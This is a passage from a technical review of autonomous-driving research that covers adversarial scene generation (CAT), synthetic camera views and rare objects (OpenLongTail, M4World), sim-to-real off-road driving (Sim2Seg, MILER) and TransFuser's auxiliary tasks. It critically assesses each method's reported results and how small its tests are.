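Generating a scene takes about three seconds, compared with two and a half minutes for STRIVE, an earlier method. That speed makes it practical to update the attacks over thousands of training runs.

On 100 recorded scenes that the controller had not trained on, CAT reduced the crash rate from 43.3% to 28.2% in adversarial traffic and from 19.9% to 13.4% in replayed traffic. The controller still completed almost the same share of its routes in replayed traffic. When the researchers instead prepared all the attacks before training, against the human driver's recorded path, the crash rates were 37.0% in adversarial traffic and 17.2% in replayed traffic, so much of CAT's gain came from aiming the attacks at the controller's current driving. Hand-written attacks reduced the rates to 30.3% and 15.6%, but the controller completed only 62.4% of its routes in replayed traffic,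 down from 72.9%, apparently because it had become too cautious.

The replayed scenes are the more independent test, since CAT also generated the adversarial scenes. But a controller that crashes in 13% of ordinary recorded scenes still drives poorly. Zhang and colleagues altered only vehicles and left pedestrians and cyclists to later work, because predicting their movement requires a different network.

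### Side views for a single camera

KING and CAT make familiar vehicles behave in unusual ways, but a controller that has never encountered a work zone or an animal on the road needs new images. Drivers' dashboard cameras have already recorded many such events. However, these cameras usually record only the view ahead, while many end-to-end controllers expect several synchronised views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) uses a video generator to fill in the missing views.

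Dashcam videos lack a reliable record of how the car moved, so OpenLongTail estimates the car's path with an existing network, MapAnything. It then smooths the path, because a shaky one would make the generated views shake too. Smoothing cut the path's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, by 94% without increasing the position error.

A second network estimates the distance to the surface at each pixel of the front view. The program can then project those pixels into the side cameras, whose views partly overlap with the front camera's. The rear cameras' views don't overlap with it, but as the car moves forwards, things that were in front of it end up behind it, so OpenLongTail uses earlier front images to fill in parts of the rear views.

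These projections leave large gaps for the video generator to fill. To keep the views consistent, the generator receives the line of sight for each small patch of each image, expressed as six numbers:

r = (d, o × d)

The vector d is the direction of the line and o is the position of the camera. Parallel lines have the same d, and the cross product o × d identifies which of them the camera is pointing along. All cameras use the same coordinate system, so the generator can identify when two of them view the same place. It produces the views in a fixed order, starting with the sides, and uses finished views to guide their neighbours.

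In scenes the generator had not trained on, 82% of the matching points between views agreed with the cameras' geometry, compared with 19% for the best of four earlier methods. Individual pixels are much less accurate. The generated left view has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.3 decibels, a typical error of about 22% of the brightness range, whereas SimScale rejected reconstructions below 27 decibels. The generator has to fill in whatever the front camera never recorded, such as the far end of a side street, and the result can be plausible without matching the real street.

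### OpenLongTail's closed-loop test

Liu and colleagues used the generated data to fine-tune Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model with about 10 billion parameters. The model takes four camera views. The original front image and a magnified crop of it are real, and OpenLongTail generates only the left and right views. The researchers then had the model drive in AlpaSim through complex intersections and events with cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones.

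They trained versions with real and with generated side views, using rare events from an NVIDIA collection and, in some versions, from Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving. A version trained only on ordinary drives served as a baseline:

| Data for fine-tuning | Average score | Collisions | Score, complex intersections | Score, uncommon vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% | 0.457 | 0.575 |
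| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% | 0.659 | 0.733 |
| Same, plus NVIDIA rare events, real side views | 0.764 | 0% | 0.743 | 0.758 |
| Same, plus NVIDIA rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% | 0.747 | 0.717 |
| Same, plus NVIDIA and Waymo rare events, real side views | 0.736 | 5.6% | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| Same, plus NVIDIA and Waymo rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% | 0.699 | 0.765 |

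The 10,000 randomly chosen drives account for about 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise. Adding rare events raised the score by a further 0.032 with generated side views and 0.048 with real ones. No version added the same number of ordinary drives instead, so these gains may partly reflect a larger training set.

The test is also very small. The paper mentions 53 events, each driven twice, but the published averages are consistent with only 18 events: eight complex intersections, two events with cyclists, six with uncommon vehicles and two in work zones. Weighting the four category scores by these numbers reproduces the average scores to within rounding, and 11.1% is two out of 18. If this reading is right, the rare-event data prevented two crashes, both at complex intersections. With generated side views, the score rose only at complex intersections and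 fell slightly in the other three categories, compared with the version trained on ordinary drives.

Generated side views did almost as well as real ones. This may be because they are good substitutes, as the method intended, but Alpamayo R1 may also make little use of side views in these events and rely mainly on the front images, which are real in both versions. Training a version with blank side views would help distinguish these explanations.

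Adding the Waymo events improved the generated-data version's scores for uncommon vehicles, cyclists and work zones but lowered its score at complex intersections, where one crash returned. In NVIDIA's collection, Liu and colleagues counted 671 examples of cones or temporary markings that override the normal lanes and 62 of police officers or workers directing traffic. The Waymo clips have 52 of the first and none of the second. They conclude that extra rare events help most when they resemble those in the test. More data labelled "complex intersection" did not help with officers directing traffic if the new clips contained no officers.

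Both collections came from vehicles equipped for autonomous-driving research, not from private dashcams. The researchers also applied OpenLongTail to consumer footage from Nexar, a dashcam company, and showed examples of plausible surrounding views. They did not train a controller on that footage, so its value for driving is still unknown.

### A truck hidden behind its load

OpenLongTail requires a video of each event it adds to the training data, whereas *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generates many new scenes from only a few recordings of a rare object. M4World is a world model that produces synchronised video from several cameras along with LiDAR measurements. A developer specifies the road layout, the car's motion and the positions of other objects. The developer also gives each object a three-dimensional box, a category, a reference picture and a written description, to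 control its appearance as well as its position.

Cheng and colleagues examined the case of a truck carrying large trees. From behind, the branches cover almost all of the truck, so it looks more like a moving hedge than a vehicle. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of such trucks.

After general training, M4World still could not reliably draw objects this rare. The researchers therefore adapted it separately, with half the training examples from the tree-truck clips and half from ordinary driving. They froze the original network and trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA adapters) for a few hundred steps. Retraining the whole network on so few clips could have reduced the variety of its output and weakened its control over other objects.

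The adapted model produced 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks in different surroundings. Cheng and colleagues mixed them with 50,000 real clips and trained an object detector on the combined set. They tested it on real images with 99 labelled boxes around tree-hauling trucks and on a regular test set:

| Training data for the detector | Recall, tree-hauling trucks | Mean average precision, regular set |
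|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real and 500 synthetic clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, so the detector went from finding one of the 99 boxes to finding 69. Mean average precision, which also takes false alarms into account and averages over all object categories, hardly changed. The detector is therefore unlikely to have gained recall by labelling everything as a truck. This is a large effect given that the synthetic clips made up only about 1% of the training set.

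The result measures only detection. A detector identifies a vehicle ahead but does not decide whether to brake, keep a longer distance in case a tree falls off, or change lanes. PlanT 2.0 failed at roadblocks even though it was given their positions, which suggests that better detection may not lead to better driving. Cheng and colleagues leave for future work any tests in which a driving policy interacts with the generated world.

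Labelling is also easy for detection, because the box the developer uses to place the truck in M4World's video also serves as the label. This works only if the truck appears in that box. In a check on generated videos, a vision-language model found the requested type of object in 90.6% of the image crops, compared with 95.4% for real videos. It judged that the object matched its reference picture in 62.7% of crops, compared with 87.0% for real videos. These figures cover traffic in general, and the results for rare trucks may be worse.

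The 99 boxes could come from very few trucks, since a single truck filmed for ten seconds at ten images per second would yield about 100. Cheng and colleagues do not say how many trucks the test contains or whether it excludes the clips used to adapt the generator. They also did not test the simpler alternative of repeating the few real clips many times in the detector's training set. The jump in recall is good evidence that the detector lacked examples of this object, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work on other rare objects.

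### Other vehicles' views from roadside sensors

A generator can also start from real traffic seen from above. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data*, combine recordings from cameras and LiDAR sensors mounted beside a junction, then generate the video that a passing vehicle's seven cameras would have recorded. They take all the vehicles' movements from the recording and generate only the new views, partly because world models can produce convincing images without getting physics or human behaviour right.

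They trained three object detectors on real images alone and with varying amounts of generated data added. Adding half as many generated frames as real ones raised mean average precision from 44.5% to 47.8% for the first detector, from 42.0% to 45.3% for the second and from 44.3% to 47.7% for the third. Doubling the amount of generated data reduced the gain for all three, most clearly for the first and third. They tested the detectors on real images from a vehicle, so the gains don't come only from getting used to the generator's images.

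However, all 89 traffic sequences came from a single junction, and these are also detection results. Unlike M4World's clips, the roadside recordings provide a real driver's path for each generated view. A developer could use these pairs for imitation learning, much as Sonmez and colleagues used the paths of surrounding vehicles. The researchers themselves list training end-to-end controllers and running closed-loop tests as further work.

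Company announcements require a similar distinction between what a simulator can display and whether its data improves a controller. Waymo's 2026 comparison of its world model with pure reconstruction concerned the first. To show a training gain, researchers need to train the same controller with and without generated data and give both versions the same test. OpenLongTail does this in its comparison between 0.716 and 0.748, though the comparison is small, and so do the retraining experiments with KING and CAT.

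### Naming the case in advance

A developer must know that tree-hauling trucks exist and that the detector misses them before generating one. Each rare object also needs its own round of adaptation. One variant of M4World needs no rare clips. An image editor replaces an object in the first frame, such as a bus, with a rare one, such as a cement mixer, and the model continues the video from there. The developer still has to think of the rare object to insert.

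OpenLongTail relaxes this requirement somewhat, because an event can enter the training data without anyone having imagined it. But a camera must have recorded it, and someone has to find the clip among the uneventful ones. The missing traffic officers in the Waymo clips show how easily a broad category can leave out an important case.

KING and CAT generate accidents without a list of accident types, which is an advantage over scenes written by hand. Hanselmann and colleagues set only a collision as the goal of KING's search, then grouped the resulting collisions into several kinds. But the search can vary only what its designers made variable. KING changes the steering and acceleration of vehicles that must stay on the road, so it will never produce a flooded street, a cyclist, or a car that mounts the pavement.

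*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the work involved in naming cases. Its benchmark, SemanticPlan, contains more than 50 types of rare scenario, each with one to eight hand-designed road users. Every road user has written instructions, which a vision-language model carries out by choosing actions such as walking, picking up an object or getting into a car. Placing these road users on several real streets produced more than 230 scenarios.

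The researchers used SemanticPlan to test planners, not to train them. In the collision-prone scenarios, PDM Hybrid did best of the eight planners, scoring 0.651 out of 1. Diffusion Planner made the most progress along its routes but scored only 0.373 overall because its safety score was low. Language instructions make new scenarios quicker to write, and the characters can improvise within them, but a person still chose every type of scenario.

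### Getting the behaviour and the right answer

Rare generated scenes can mislead a controller if the people in them behave unrealistically. In SemanticPlan, simulated people moved at an average of 2.04 metres per second, about twice the 0.97 in real recordings. Their tasks, such as running after a dropped object, may explain part of the difference. But a controller trained on these scenes might learn to expect pedestrians to clear the road in half the usual time. KING's traffic has a similar weakness, because its cost function rewards closeness to the controlled car and contains no model of how people drive. CAT addresses this with predicted probabilities, but a predictor trained on ordinary traffic may be poor at predicting how people behave just before a crash.

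Invented side views can also leave out what the driver was reacting to. If a driver brakes for a cyclist approaching from the left, outside the front camera's view, the generator has no evidence of the cyclist and may draw an empty street. A controller that imitates the recorded braking then learns to brake for no visible reason. Liu and colleagues' results do not show how often this happens.

Each method also depends on its source of correct actions. KING takes them from a program with perfect information, so it can use only the scenes in which that program avoids a crash. CAT uses a reward instead of correct actions, which works for collisions because everyone agrees that a crash is bad. With OpenLongTail, the controller learns from the filmed car's path, so a dashcam video of poor driving would need a different label to be safe for imitation.

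The right response to a novel scene is often harder to define than the absence of a crash. Gu and colleagues had to write separate rules for many of their scenarios, including rules about areas the car should avoid and instructions from traffic police. They also needed rules for honking, which can clear a blocked road but is inappropriate when directed at medical staff.

A general instruction to be careful did not replace these rules. The researchers added a language model to a simple planner to handle decisions such as when to honk or change lanes. When they also let it stop the car, the planner's average penalty in the general scenarios fell from 0.561 to 0.146, but progress along the route fell from 0.600 to 0.395. The overall score, which also covers the honking scenarios, fell from 0.389 to 0.309, below the 0.353 that the planner scored without a language model.

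## Driving on rough terrain after training only in simulation: Sim2Seg

PilotNet's developers could correct the steering label of a shifted image because the car had a lane to return to, and ChauffeurNet learned to stay on the road using a map that marks the road's edge. Off-road terrain has no lanes and often no clear edge. If a developer shifts a recorded hillside image to simulate a vehicle half a metre further right, that vehicle's right wheels may be in a ditch, and steering straight back to the recorded path may lead into a rock. PilotNet's method of shifting pixels also assumed flat ground.

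A controller could instead learn by trial and error, but crashes on real ground are expensive. In *TADPO*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a controller on a two-ton off-road vehicle and warn that any collision would cause significant damage. Learning from scratch also takes a lot of practice. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) needed more than two million simulated drives to train their controller.

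*Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Seg* (So, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes an off-road driving controller trained entirely in simulation, without any real images. The method, Sim2Seg, combines synthetic off-road terrain, semantic segmentation and depth prediction. The controller then steered a Polaris RZR, a full-size off-road buggy, using images from a single camera.

### From random colours to a map of six classes

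Sim2Seg starts with domain randomisation, which randomly varies a simulator's appearance during training. If rocks appear in hundreds of colours and many kinds of light, a network has to recognise them by shape, and a real rock may then look like another variation. In three simulated landscapes (a meadow, a forested valley and a canyon), So and colleagues randomised the textures of all objects, the colour and direction of the light, and the camera's position and field of view.

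Domain randomisation often isn't enough by itself. In *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small robot trained with domain randomisation covered a distance of 2.91 on one real track before its run ended early, compared with 9.63 for a newer method. The network also has to learn to ignore the random variation while learning its task.

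*Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (2018) separated these two jobs for a robot arm that picks up objects. One network, RCAN, translated randomised images into a single standard style, and a second network learned to grasp from the translated images. Without training on real data, the arm picked up 70% of unfamiliar real objects, almost double the success rate with domain randomisation alone.

Sim2Seg adapts this idea by translating each image into a segmentation map with six classes: trees and bushes, ground, sky, rocks, road, and logs. The simulator knows what every pixel shows, so it can supply the correct maps without human labelling. So and colleagues collected 200,000 examples from each landscape and trained the translator to reduce

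L = L_seg + 10 L_depth

L_seg measures the error in the predicted classes. L_depth is the average error in predicted distance, where the target is the true distance on obstacles and zero everywhere else. A third term comes from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the translator's maps from the simulator's. The distinction was too easy to make at first, because the simulator's maps give each pixel one class while the translator outputs probabilities. The researchers fixed this by passing the image and the map through a few extra layers before the discriminator compares them.

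### Learning to drive from the map

The driving network receives the segmentation map, the vehicle's recent path, its current position and a goal. It learns by reinforcement learning in all three landscapes at once. Its reward is a weighted sum:

r = λ_g r_goal + λ_u r_upright + λ_s r_steer + λ_c r_collision

Before weighting, r_goal is 100 when the vehicle comes within 2 metres of the goal and −1 at every other step. r_upright is −1/180 of the vehicle's tilt in degrees, so a tilt of 18 degrees gives −0.1. r_steer penalises sharp steering, and r_collision is −1 in a collision.

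A vehicle that steers at random rarely earns the 100 points for reaching its goal, so Sim2Seg also used hindsight relabelling. If the vehicle aims for one place and ends up at another, the program stores a copy of the drive with the second place as its goal, and the network learns from that copy as a success.

The network outputs five pairs of steering and acceleration values. Software turns them into a short path, and a conventional controller follows it. This reduces the effect of differences between the simulated and real vehicles, because the network doesn't have to model how strongly the real one responds to the throttle. However, the acceleration values range from 0 to 1, so the planned speed can stay constant or increase but never decrease.

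On the real vehicle, camera images pass through the same translator, with its weights fixed. The driving network therefore receives the same kind of map as in training, and the translator has to handle the difference in appearance between simulated and real images. Training the whole system took 48 hours on one graphics processor.

### When the prediction is wrong

In Sim2Seg, the driving network's only visual input is the segmentation map. Depth prediction is an auxiliary task that improves the translator's features during training. In TransFuser, by contrast, both segmentation and depth are auxiliary tasks.

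A wrong segmentation map can directly cause a wrong action, because the driving network receives no other image. If the translator labels a rock as ground, the driving network cannot detect the rock. The map also omits the translator's uncertainty, because it gives each pixel a single class. A pixel with a 51% predicted probability of being ground and a 49% probability of being rock gets the same label as one that is certainly ground. The driving network trained on the translator's output for simulated images, which included some of the translator's mistakes, but real images may cause different ones.

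A wrong depth prediction can't mislead the driving network in this way. It matters only if it reflects poor internal features, which may also make the segmentation worse. However, a controller doesn't have to use what it learned from an auxiliary task, so it may predict a rock's distance correctly and still hit the rock. When the driving network's input is a map, engineers can at least check what it received. The map also removes textures and colours that the network could otherwise use as shortcuts.

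### Tests on recorded drives and one real vehicle

So and colleagues ran most of their tests on recordings of people driving the Polaris at two places in California, the Arroyo Seco trails and Helendale in the Mojave Desert. For each recorded moment, the controller received the camera image and, as its goal, the place the driver reached about three seconds later. The researchers compared the controller's planned path with the driver's. The test was open-loop, so errors could not build up.

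They compared Sim2Seg with random actions, with a controller trained by domain randomisation alone, and with a conventional system that uses LiDAR to map the terrain. Lower numbers are better. The first number in each pair is for Arroyo Seco and the second for Helendale:

| Method | Difference in direction | Path error | Final distance from goal (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.354 / 0.318 | 1.693 / 2.128 | 0.691 / 0.751 |
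| Domain randomisation alone | 0.292 / 0.305 | 0.945 / 1.546 | 0.452 / 0.501 |
| Conventional system with LiDAR | 0.070 / 0.106 | 0.812 / 2.498 | 0.653 / 0.868 |
| Sim2Seg | 0.147 / 0.158 | 0.471 / 0.747 | 0.287 / 0.383 |

Sim2Seg's direction and path errors were roughly half those of domain randomisation alone at both sites. This is good evidence that translating images into a map helps with unfamiliar terrain.

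So and colleagues also claim that Sim2Seg performs "equally as well" as the conventional system, which took thousands of hours to build. The evidence for this is weaker. The conventional system matched the driver's direction much more closely, but its paths ended far from the goal, and at Helendale they ended even farther away than those from random actions. A system that plans to drive more slowly than the human did would produce this pattern, so the distance measure may partly reflect speed.

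The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time and repeated the Arroyo Seco test. Without the depth task, the difference in direction rose from 0.147 to 0.174 and the path error from 0.471 to 0.588. The depth task probably helped, but the difference in direction varied by about as much across the five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.027 and 0.036. Replacing the translator with RCAN, which outputs a colour image, raised the path error more, to 0.737. Planning one step instead of five raised it to 0.910.

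Training only in the meadow barely changed the results, perhaps because Arroyo Seco is also fairly flat. Sim2Seg reports that adding only 400 examples of real driving improved performance. The final distance from the goal fell slightly, from 0.287 to 0.266, but the direction and path errors did not improve.

They also let Sim2Seg drive the Polaris at Arroyo Seco, where it planned a new path up to ten times a second. In their example, it identified a rock and steered around it. They did not report how far it drove or how often a person had to intervene, so the test shows the transfer can work but not how reliably.

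The translator sometimes mistook shadows for objects and had trouble with small shrubs that looked much like the ground behind them. The driving network had trained only on goals up to 20 metres away, though So and colleagues thought 50 metres or more would be more practical, especially at higher speeds. They had not tested longer detours, such as driving around a forest.

### Longer drives in 2026

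Researchers have since measured similar transfers more thoroughly. Wu and colleagues replaced the segmentation map with image features from DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of images. They kept its weights fixed, trained the rest of the controller in a simulated forest, and tested it in a real forest near Pittsburgh. They describe this as the first use of reinforcement learning on a full-scale off-road vehicle, although So and colleagues had already demonstrated their controller on the Polaris.

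The Sim2Seg vehicle completed an 800-metre course with steep slopes and tight turns at an average of 12 kilometres per hour. It did worse on a 120-metre course with randomly placed traffic barrels, where it covered an average of 71% of the distance over 12 runs. That average is hard to interpret because all 12 runs could have ended about 35 metres short, or eight could have succeeded while the other four failed near the start.

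MILER is closer to Sim2Seg because its driving network also learns from a map of classes. Steinecker and colleagues removed images from the simulator. A program generates 3,800 random overhead maps that divide the ground into drivable (paved road or gravel), semi-drivable (grass) and non-drivable. Each drive starts with random errors in position, heading and speed, so the network also practises recovering from them. On the real vehicle, a separate network called BEVFusion produces the same kind of map from cameras and LiDAR.

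Like KING, the simulator represents the vehicle with a simple bicycle model that ignores delays and friction. To make up for this, a virtual vehicle keeps running in the simulator during the real drive. The driving network controls the virtual vehicle, and conventional controllers steer the real one to follow it. When the researchers instead applied the network's commands directly to the real vehicle, it failed to take the first bend and stopped in front of an obstacle.

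With the full system, two vehicles weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes covered 17.3 kilometres in total, at up to 33.6 kilometres per hour, on a 3-kilometre test track with hairpin bends, barriers, gravel and tall grass. Each was supposed to complete three laps, but the heavier one stopped during its third, in rain and fading light. BEVFusion had predicted too many obstacles, so a gap that the vehicle had driven through on the previous lap now looked too narrow. This failure was safe, but a driving network can depend completely on its map. If BEVFusion had missed an obstacle instead, the vehicle might have hit it.

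The map also limited the vehicle's speed. It extended 30 metres from the vehicle, and stopping from 35 kilometres per hour took at least 28.4 metres under the researchers' braking limits.

### What a class label cannot tell about the ground

Even a correct segmentation label, such as "ground" or "grass", doesn't tell a controller whether the vehicle can drive over the surface. *Trinity* (Müller, Boerdijk et al., 2026) gives the example of a dirt path that is easy to drive on when dry but turns into impassable mud after rain. Dense grass may stop a small wheeled robot but not a tracked vehicle.

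Synthetic terrain helps networks recognise surfaces and objects. Müller and colleagues generated about 42,000 images with 204 different ground textures and tested their network on 124 real images from an outdoor site for planetary rovers. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions for classes such as trees and rocks, where 100% is a perfect match. The overlap was 23.4% after training on real images from elsewhere, 29.8% after training on synthetic images and 34.8% after training on both. Even the highest of these would be too low to be a good basis for driving.

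Simulating how the ground behaves is harder. *DGT-Map* (2026), a study of off-road route planning in CARLA, acknowledges that the simulator does not fully capture soft soil, loose rocks or mud. *Verti-WM* (Pan, Xu and Xiao, 2026) instead used about 70 minutes of real driving by a small robot to train a model of how it moves over different terrain. A controller trained in this model completed four of five real trials, compared with two of five for one transferred directly from simulation. This result suggests that a little real data can correct errors in a simulator's physics, although the difference is only two trials and the method needs an accurate terrain map in advance.

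### From rough ground to public roads

Giving a controller the same kind of input in simulation and in reality has also worked on paved roads. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a controller trained in CARLA that drove a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, without further training on real roads. It followed another car, avoided obstacles and handled a stop sign. The researchers call this a proof of concept.

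Sim2Seg would need major changes for public roads. Its six classes do not include vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights or signs, so it would have to label a pedestrian as a tree, a rock or another wrong class. The controller would also have to plan to slow down, since going around an obstacle is often impossible or illegal in traffic. MILER can brake, but its simulator contains no moving road users, and Steinecker and colleagues leave these to future work.

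## Predicting depth, segmentation and maps while learning to drive: TransFuser

Sim2Seg's driving network received a segmentation map in place of the camera image, so it could not react to anything the map left out. A controller can instead drive from the image and use segmentation only as an extra task during training. *End-to-end Learning of Driving Models from Large-scale Video Datasets* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2016) compared the two approaches.

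The researchers trained networks on dashcam videos to predict whether the driver would go straight, stop, turn left or turn right in the next third of a second. The videos had no segmentation labels, so they paired each clip with ten labelled street images from another dataset. The network learned to segment those images while it learned to predict the driver's actions, with equal weight on the two losses. They used only 1,000 clips because, in theory, a network with unlimited driving data should need no auxiliary task.

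The network with the auxiliary task predicted the driver's action correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 71.3% for one that learned from the driver's actions alone. A third network, which received only segmentation maps, was correct 61.7% of the time, probably because the maps leave out details that matter for driving. The 1.1-point gain from the auxiliary task could be due to chance, and none of the networks was tested in control of a car.

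Most of the test was also easy. In an experiment with far more videos, a network that received the car's recent speed but no images scored 80.1%, only 4.5 points below the best network with images. An auxiliary task could therefore help in the few difficult moments without changing the average score much. In one such moment, only the network with the auxiliary task predicted a stop for a distant red light.

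Chen, Palanisamy and colleagues (2018) reported a much larger benefit in *Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks*. Their Auxiliary Task Network (ATN) learned to steer from about an hour of driving on a desert track in a simple simulator, then drove on two tracks outside its training data. It left its lane 1.1 times per 10 kilometres on the suburban track and 2.6 times on the mountain track, compared with 3.2 and 7.6 times without segmentation. On comma.ai's highway recordings, segmentation reduced failures from 10.9 to 4.3 per 10 kilometres, but that test was open-loop. A failure meant that the predicted steering angle differed from the human driver's by more than five degrees for ten predictions in a row.

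Despite its name, the ATN feeds the segmentation map to the controller along with the camera image. Removing segmentation therefore took away information the controller used while driving, as well as whatever the segmentation network had learned from public datasets of labelled images. The simulator results are good evidence that a controller steers better on unfamiliar roads when it receives both the image and the map, but they don't show that learning to segment improves the controller's own features.

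### TransFuser's two branches

Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) trained TransFuser with four auxiliary tasks, then removed the tasks to measure their effect. The controller drives in CARLA using cameras and LiDAR. One branch of the network processes an image of 704 by 160 pixels, joined together from three cameras. The other processes LiDAR data as an overhead grid of 256 by 256 cells, which covers 32 metres ahead of the car and 16 metres to each side. The grid counts laser points above the ground separately from those on or below it.

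The branches exchange information at four stages, through a mechanism called attention. At each stage, the network divides the image features into 110 patches and the grid features into 64. For each patch i, it then computes a weighted average over all 174 patches:

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √D)

The vector vⱼ holds the information that patch j can pass on. The network computes the vectors qᵢ and kⱼ, each containing D numbers, from patches i and j. The weights for each patch add up to 1. With only two patches and exponents of 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. During training, the network learns which patches should receive large weights. At a junction, for example, a grid patch with a crossing car can take in information from the image patch that shows the traffic light.

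Each branch ends in 512 numbers, and the network adds the two sets together. From this sum and the next goal on the route, it predicts four waypoints, which conventional controllers turn into steering, throttle and brake. The driving loss adds up the errors in both coordinates:

L_drive = Σₜ (|xₜ − xₜ*| + |yₜ − yₜ*|)

Here (xₜ, yₜ) is the predicted waypoint and (xₜ*, yₜ*) is the expert's. The expert, a rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal state, supplied 228,000 training examples.

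### Four auxiliary tasks

Two of the auxiliary tasks use features from the camera branch, and two use features from the LiDAR branch:

| Auxiliary task | Branch | What the network predicts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth prediction | Camera | Distance at each pixel | Absolute error |
| Semantic segmentation | Camera | One of seven classes at each pixel | Cross-entropy |
| Map prediction | LiDAR | Road, lane marking or other, in 64 by 64 cells | Cross-entropy |
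| Vehicle detection | LiDAR | Position, size and orientation of other vehicles | Focal loss for position, cross-entropy and absolute error for the rest |

The seven segmentation classes are vehicle, road, red light, pedestrian, lane marking, pavement and unlabelled. Cross-entropy for one pixel is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Focal loss is a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to cells the network already classifies well. This helps because most cells contain no vehicle. The joint loss used in training combines all these losses with L_drive.

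Each training example gives TransFuser eight numbers to match from its four waypoints, compared with 112,640 labelled pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually have the same class, so the difference in useful information is smaller than the difference in counts.

The labels also provide information that the waypoints lack. When the expert is stopped, all four waypoints lie at the car's own position, whether the cause is a red light, a pedestrian or a queue of traffic. From waypoints alone, the network can learn to tell these causes apart only by comparing many examples. Segmentation labels mark the red light and the pedestrian as different classes, so training directly rewards features that distinguish them.

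### How CARLA scores a drive

Researchers usually report three figures for a closed-loop test in CARLA. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers, with a deduction for distance driven outside the route's lanes. The infraction score starts at 1 for each route, and every infraction multiplies it by a penalty. In the version that Chitta and colleagues used, the penalties are 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. The driving score combines the two:

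DS = (1/N) Σᵢ RᵢPᵢ

Rᵢ is the route completion on route i, Pᵢ is the infraction score on that route, and N is the number of routes. A car that covers 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 37.8. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the average driving score is not the product of the average route completion and the average infraction score, because the two are multiplied for each route before averaging.

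This formula can reward a car for stopping early. A car that stops after 60% of a route without an infraction scores 60. If it continues to the end but hits a vehicle and runs a red light, it scores 42. CARLA's developers announced a new infraction formula for March 2025 because participants in its public competition had learned to end their drives early. A controller that often gets stuck can also have a good infraction score because it drives less.

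### Removing the auxiliary tasks

Chitta and colleagues ran their tests on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 kilometres, with traffic as dense as the simulator allows. They trained the standard version of TransFuser three times and every altered version once, then tested each trained network three times. These are the average results:

| Auxiliary tasks in training | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
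|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.29 | 78.17 | 0.58 |
| All except depth | 56.23 | 91.80 | 0.61 |
| All except segmentation | 53.76 | 88.40 | 0.61 |
| All except map | 50.96 | 89.52 | 0.58 |
| All except vehicle detection | 53.43 | 88.49 | 0.60 |
| All four, worst training run | 49.49 | 90.67 | 0.55 |
| All four, best training run | 56.68 | 92.28 | 0.62 |

Without any auxiliary tasks, route completion fell to 78.17%, compared with 92.28% for the best standard run and 90.67% for the worst. This drop is probably too large to be due to chance. The driving score provides weaker evidence. It fell about five points below the worst standard run, but a single trained network scored from 44.15 to 59.45 in its three tests because CARLA's traffic and sensor noise vary from test to test.

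Removing any one task left the driving score within the range of the standard runs. The tasks overlap, so the remaining three may have taught the network much of what the missing one would have. For example, a network that labels vehicles in the camera image already has some feature that responds to vehicles. But route completion fell slightly below both published standard runs when segmentation, the map or vehicle detection was missing. One training run per version is too few to tell whether these small losses are real.

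Chitta and colleagues also tested data augmentation in the same way. During training, they rotated the sensor data by up to 20 degrees and adjusted the waypoints to match. Without these rotations, the driving score was 56.85, slightly above that of the best standard run. They had found rotation useful in earlier experiments, but it made no measurable difference in the final system.

### Getting further or driving more safely

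The auxiliary tasks helped the car get further along its routes, but the results don't show that they made it safer. The infraction score without them was 0.58, within the standard range of 0.55 to 0.62. But the car without auxiliary tasks covered less distance, so its infraction rate per kilometre may have been somewhat higher.

A hand-written safety rule makes the comparison harder to interpret. In all these tests, the car stopped whenever LiDAR detected something in a small area directly ahead. Extending this rule from creeping to all driving raised one standard network's infraction score from 0.46 to 0.55, a larger change than any in the table. The rule may have prevented many of the crashes that would otherwise have revealed differences between the versions.

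The car without auxiliary tasks may have covered less of its routes because it stood still for too long, though Chitta and colleagues do not give a reason. In the expert's recordings, a stationary car usually remains stationary in the next moment, so a controller that imitates them may stop and never start again. TransFuser has another hand-written rule to prevent this, which makes the car creep forward for 1.5 seconds after it has stood still for 55 seconds. Without this rule, the best standard network completed only 78.28% of its routes, almost exactly as much as the version without the four auxiliary tasks.

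### Familiar towns and free labels

The experiment does not measure how well the benefit carries over to unfamiliar roads, because Chitta and colleagues trained TransFuser in all eight public CARLA towns and Longest6 uses six of them. They did not repeat the comparison of auxiliary tasks on the secret routes of CARLA's public competition, where results can differ from those on Longest6. Their safety rule, for example, raised one standard network's driving score by seven points on Longest6 but lowered it from 50.57 to 41.93 on the secret routes. They concluded that the rule did not generalise to unknown road layouts.

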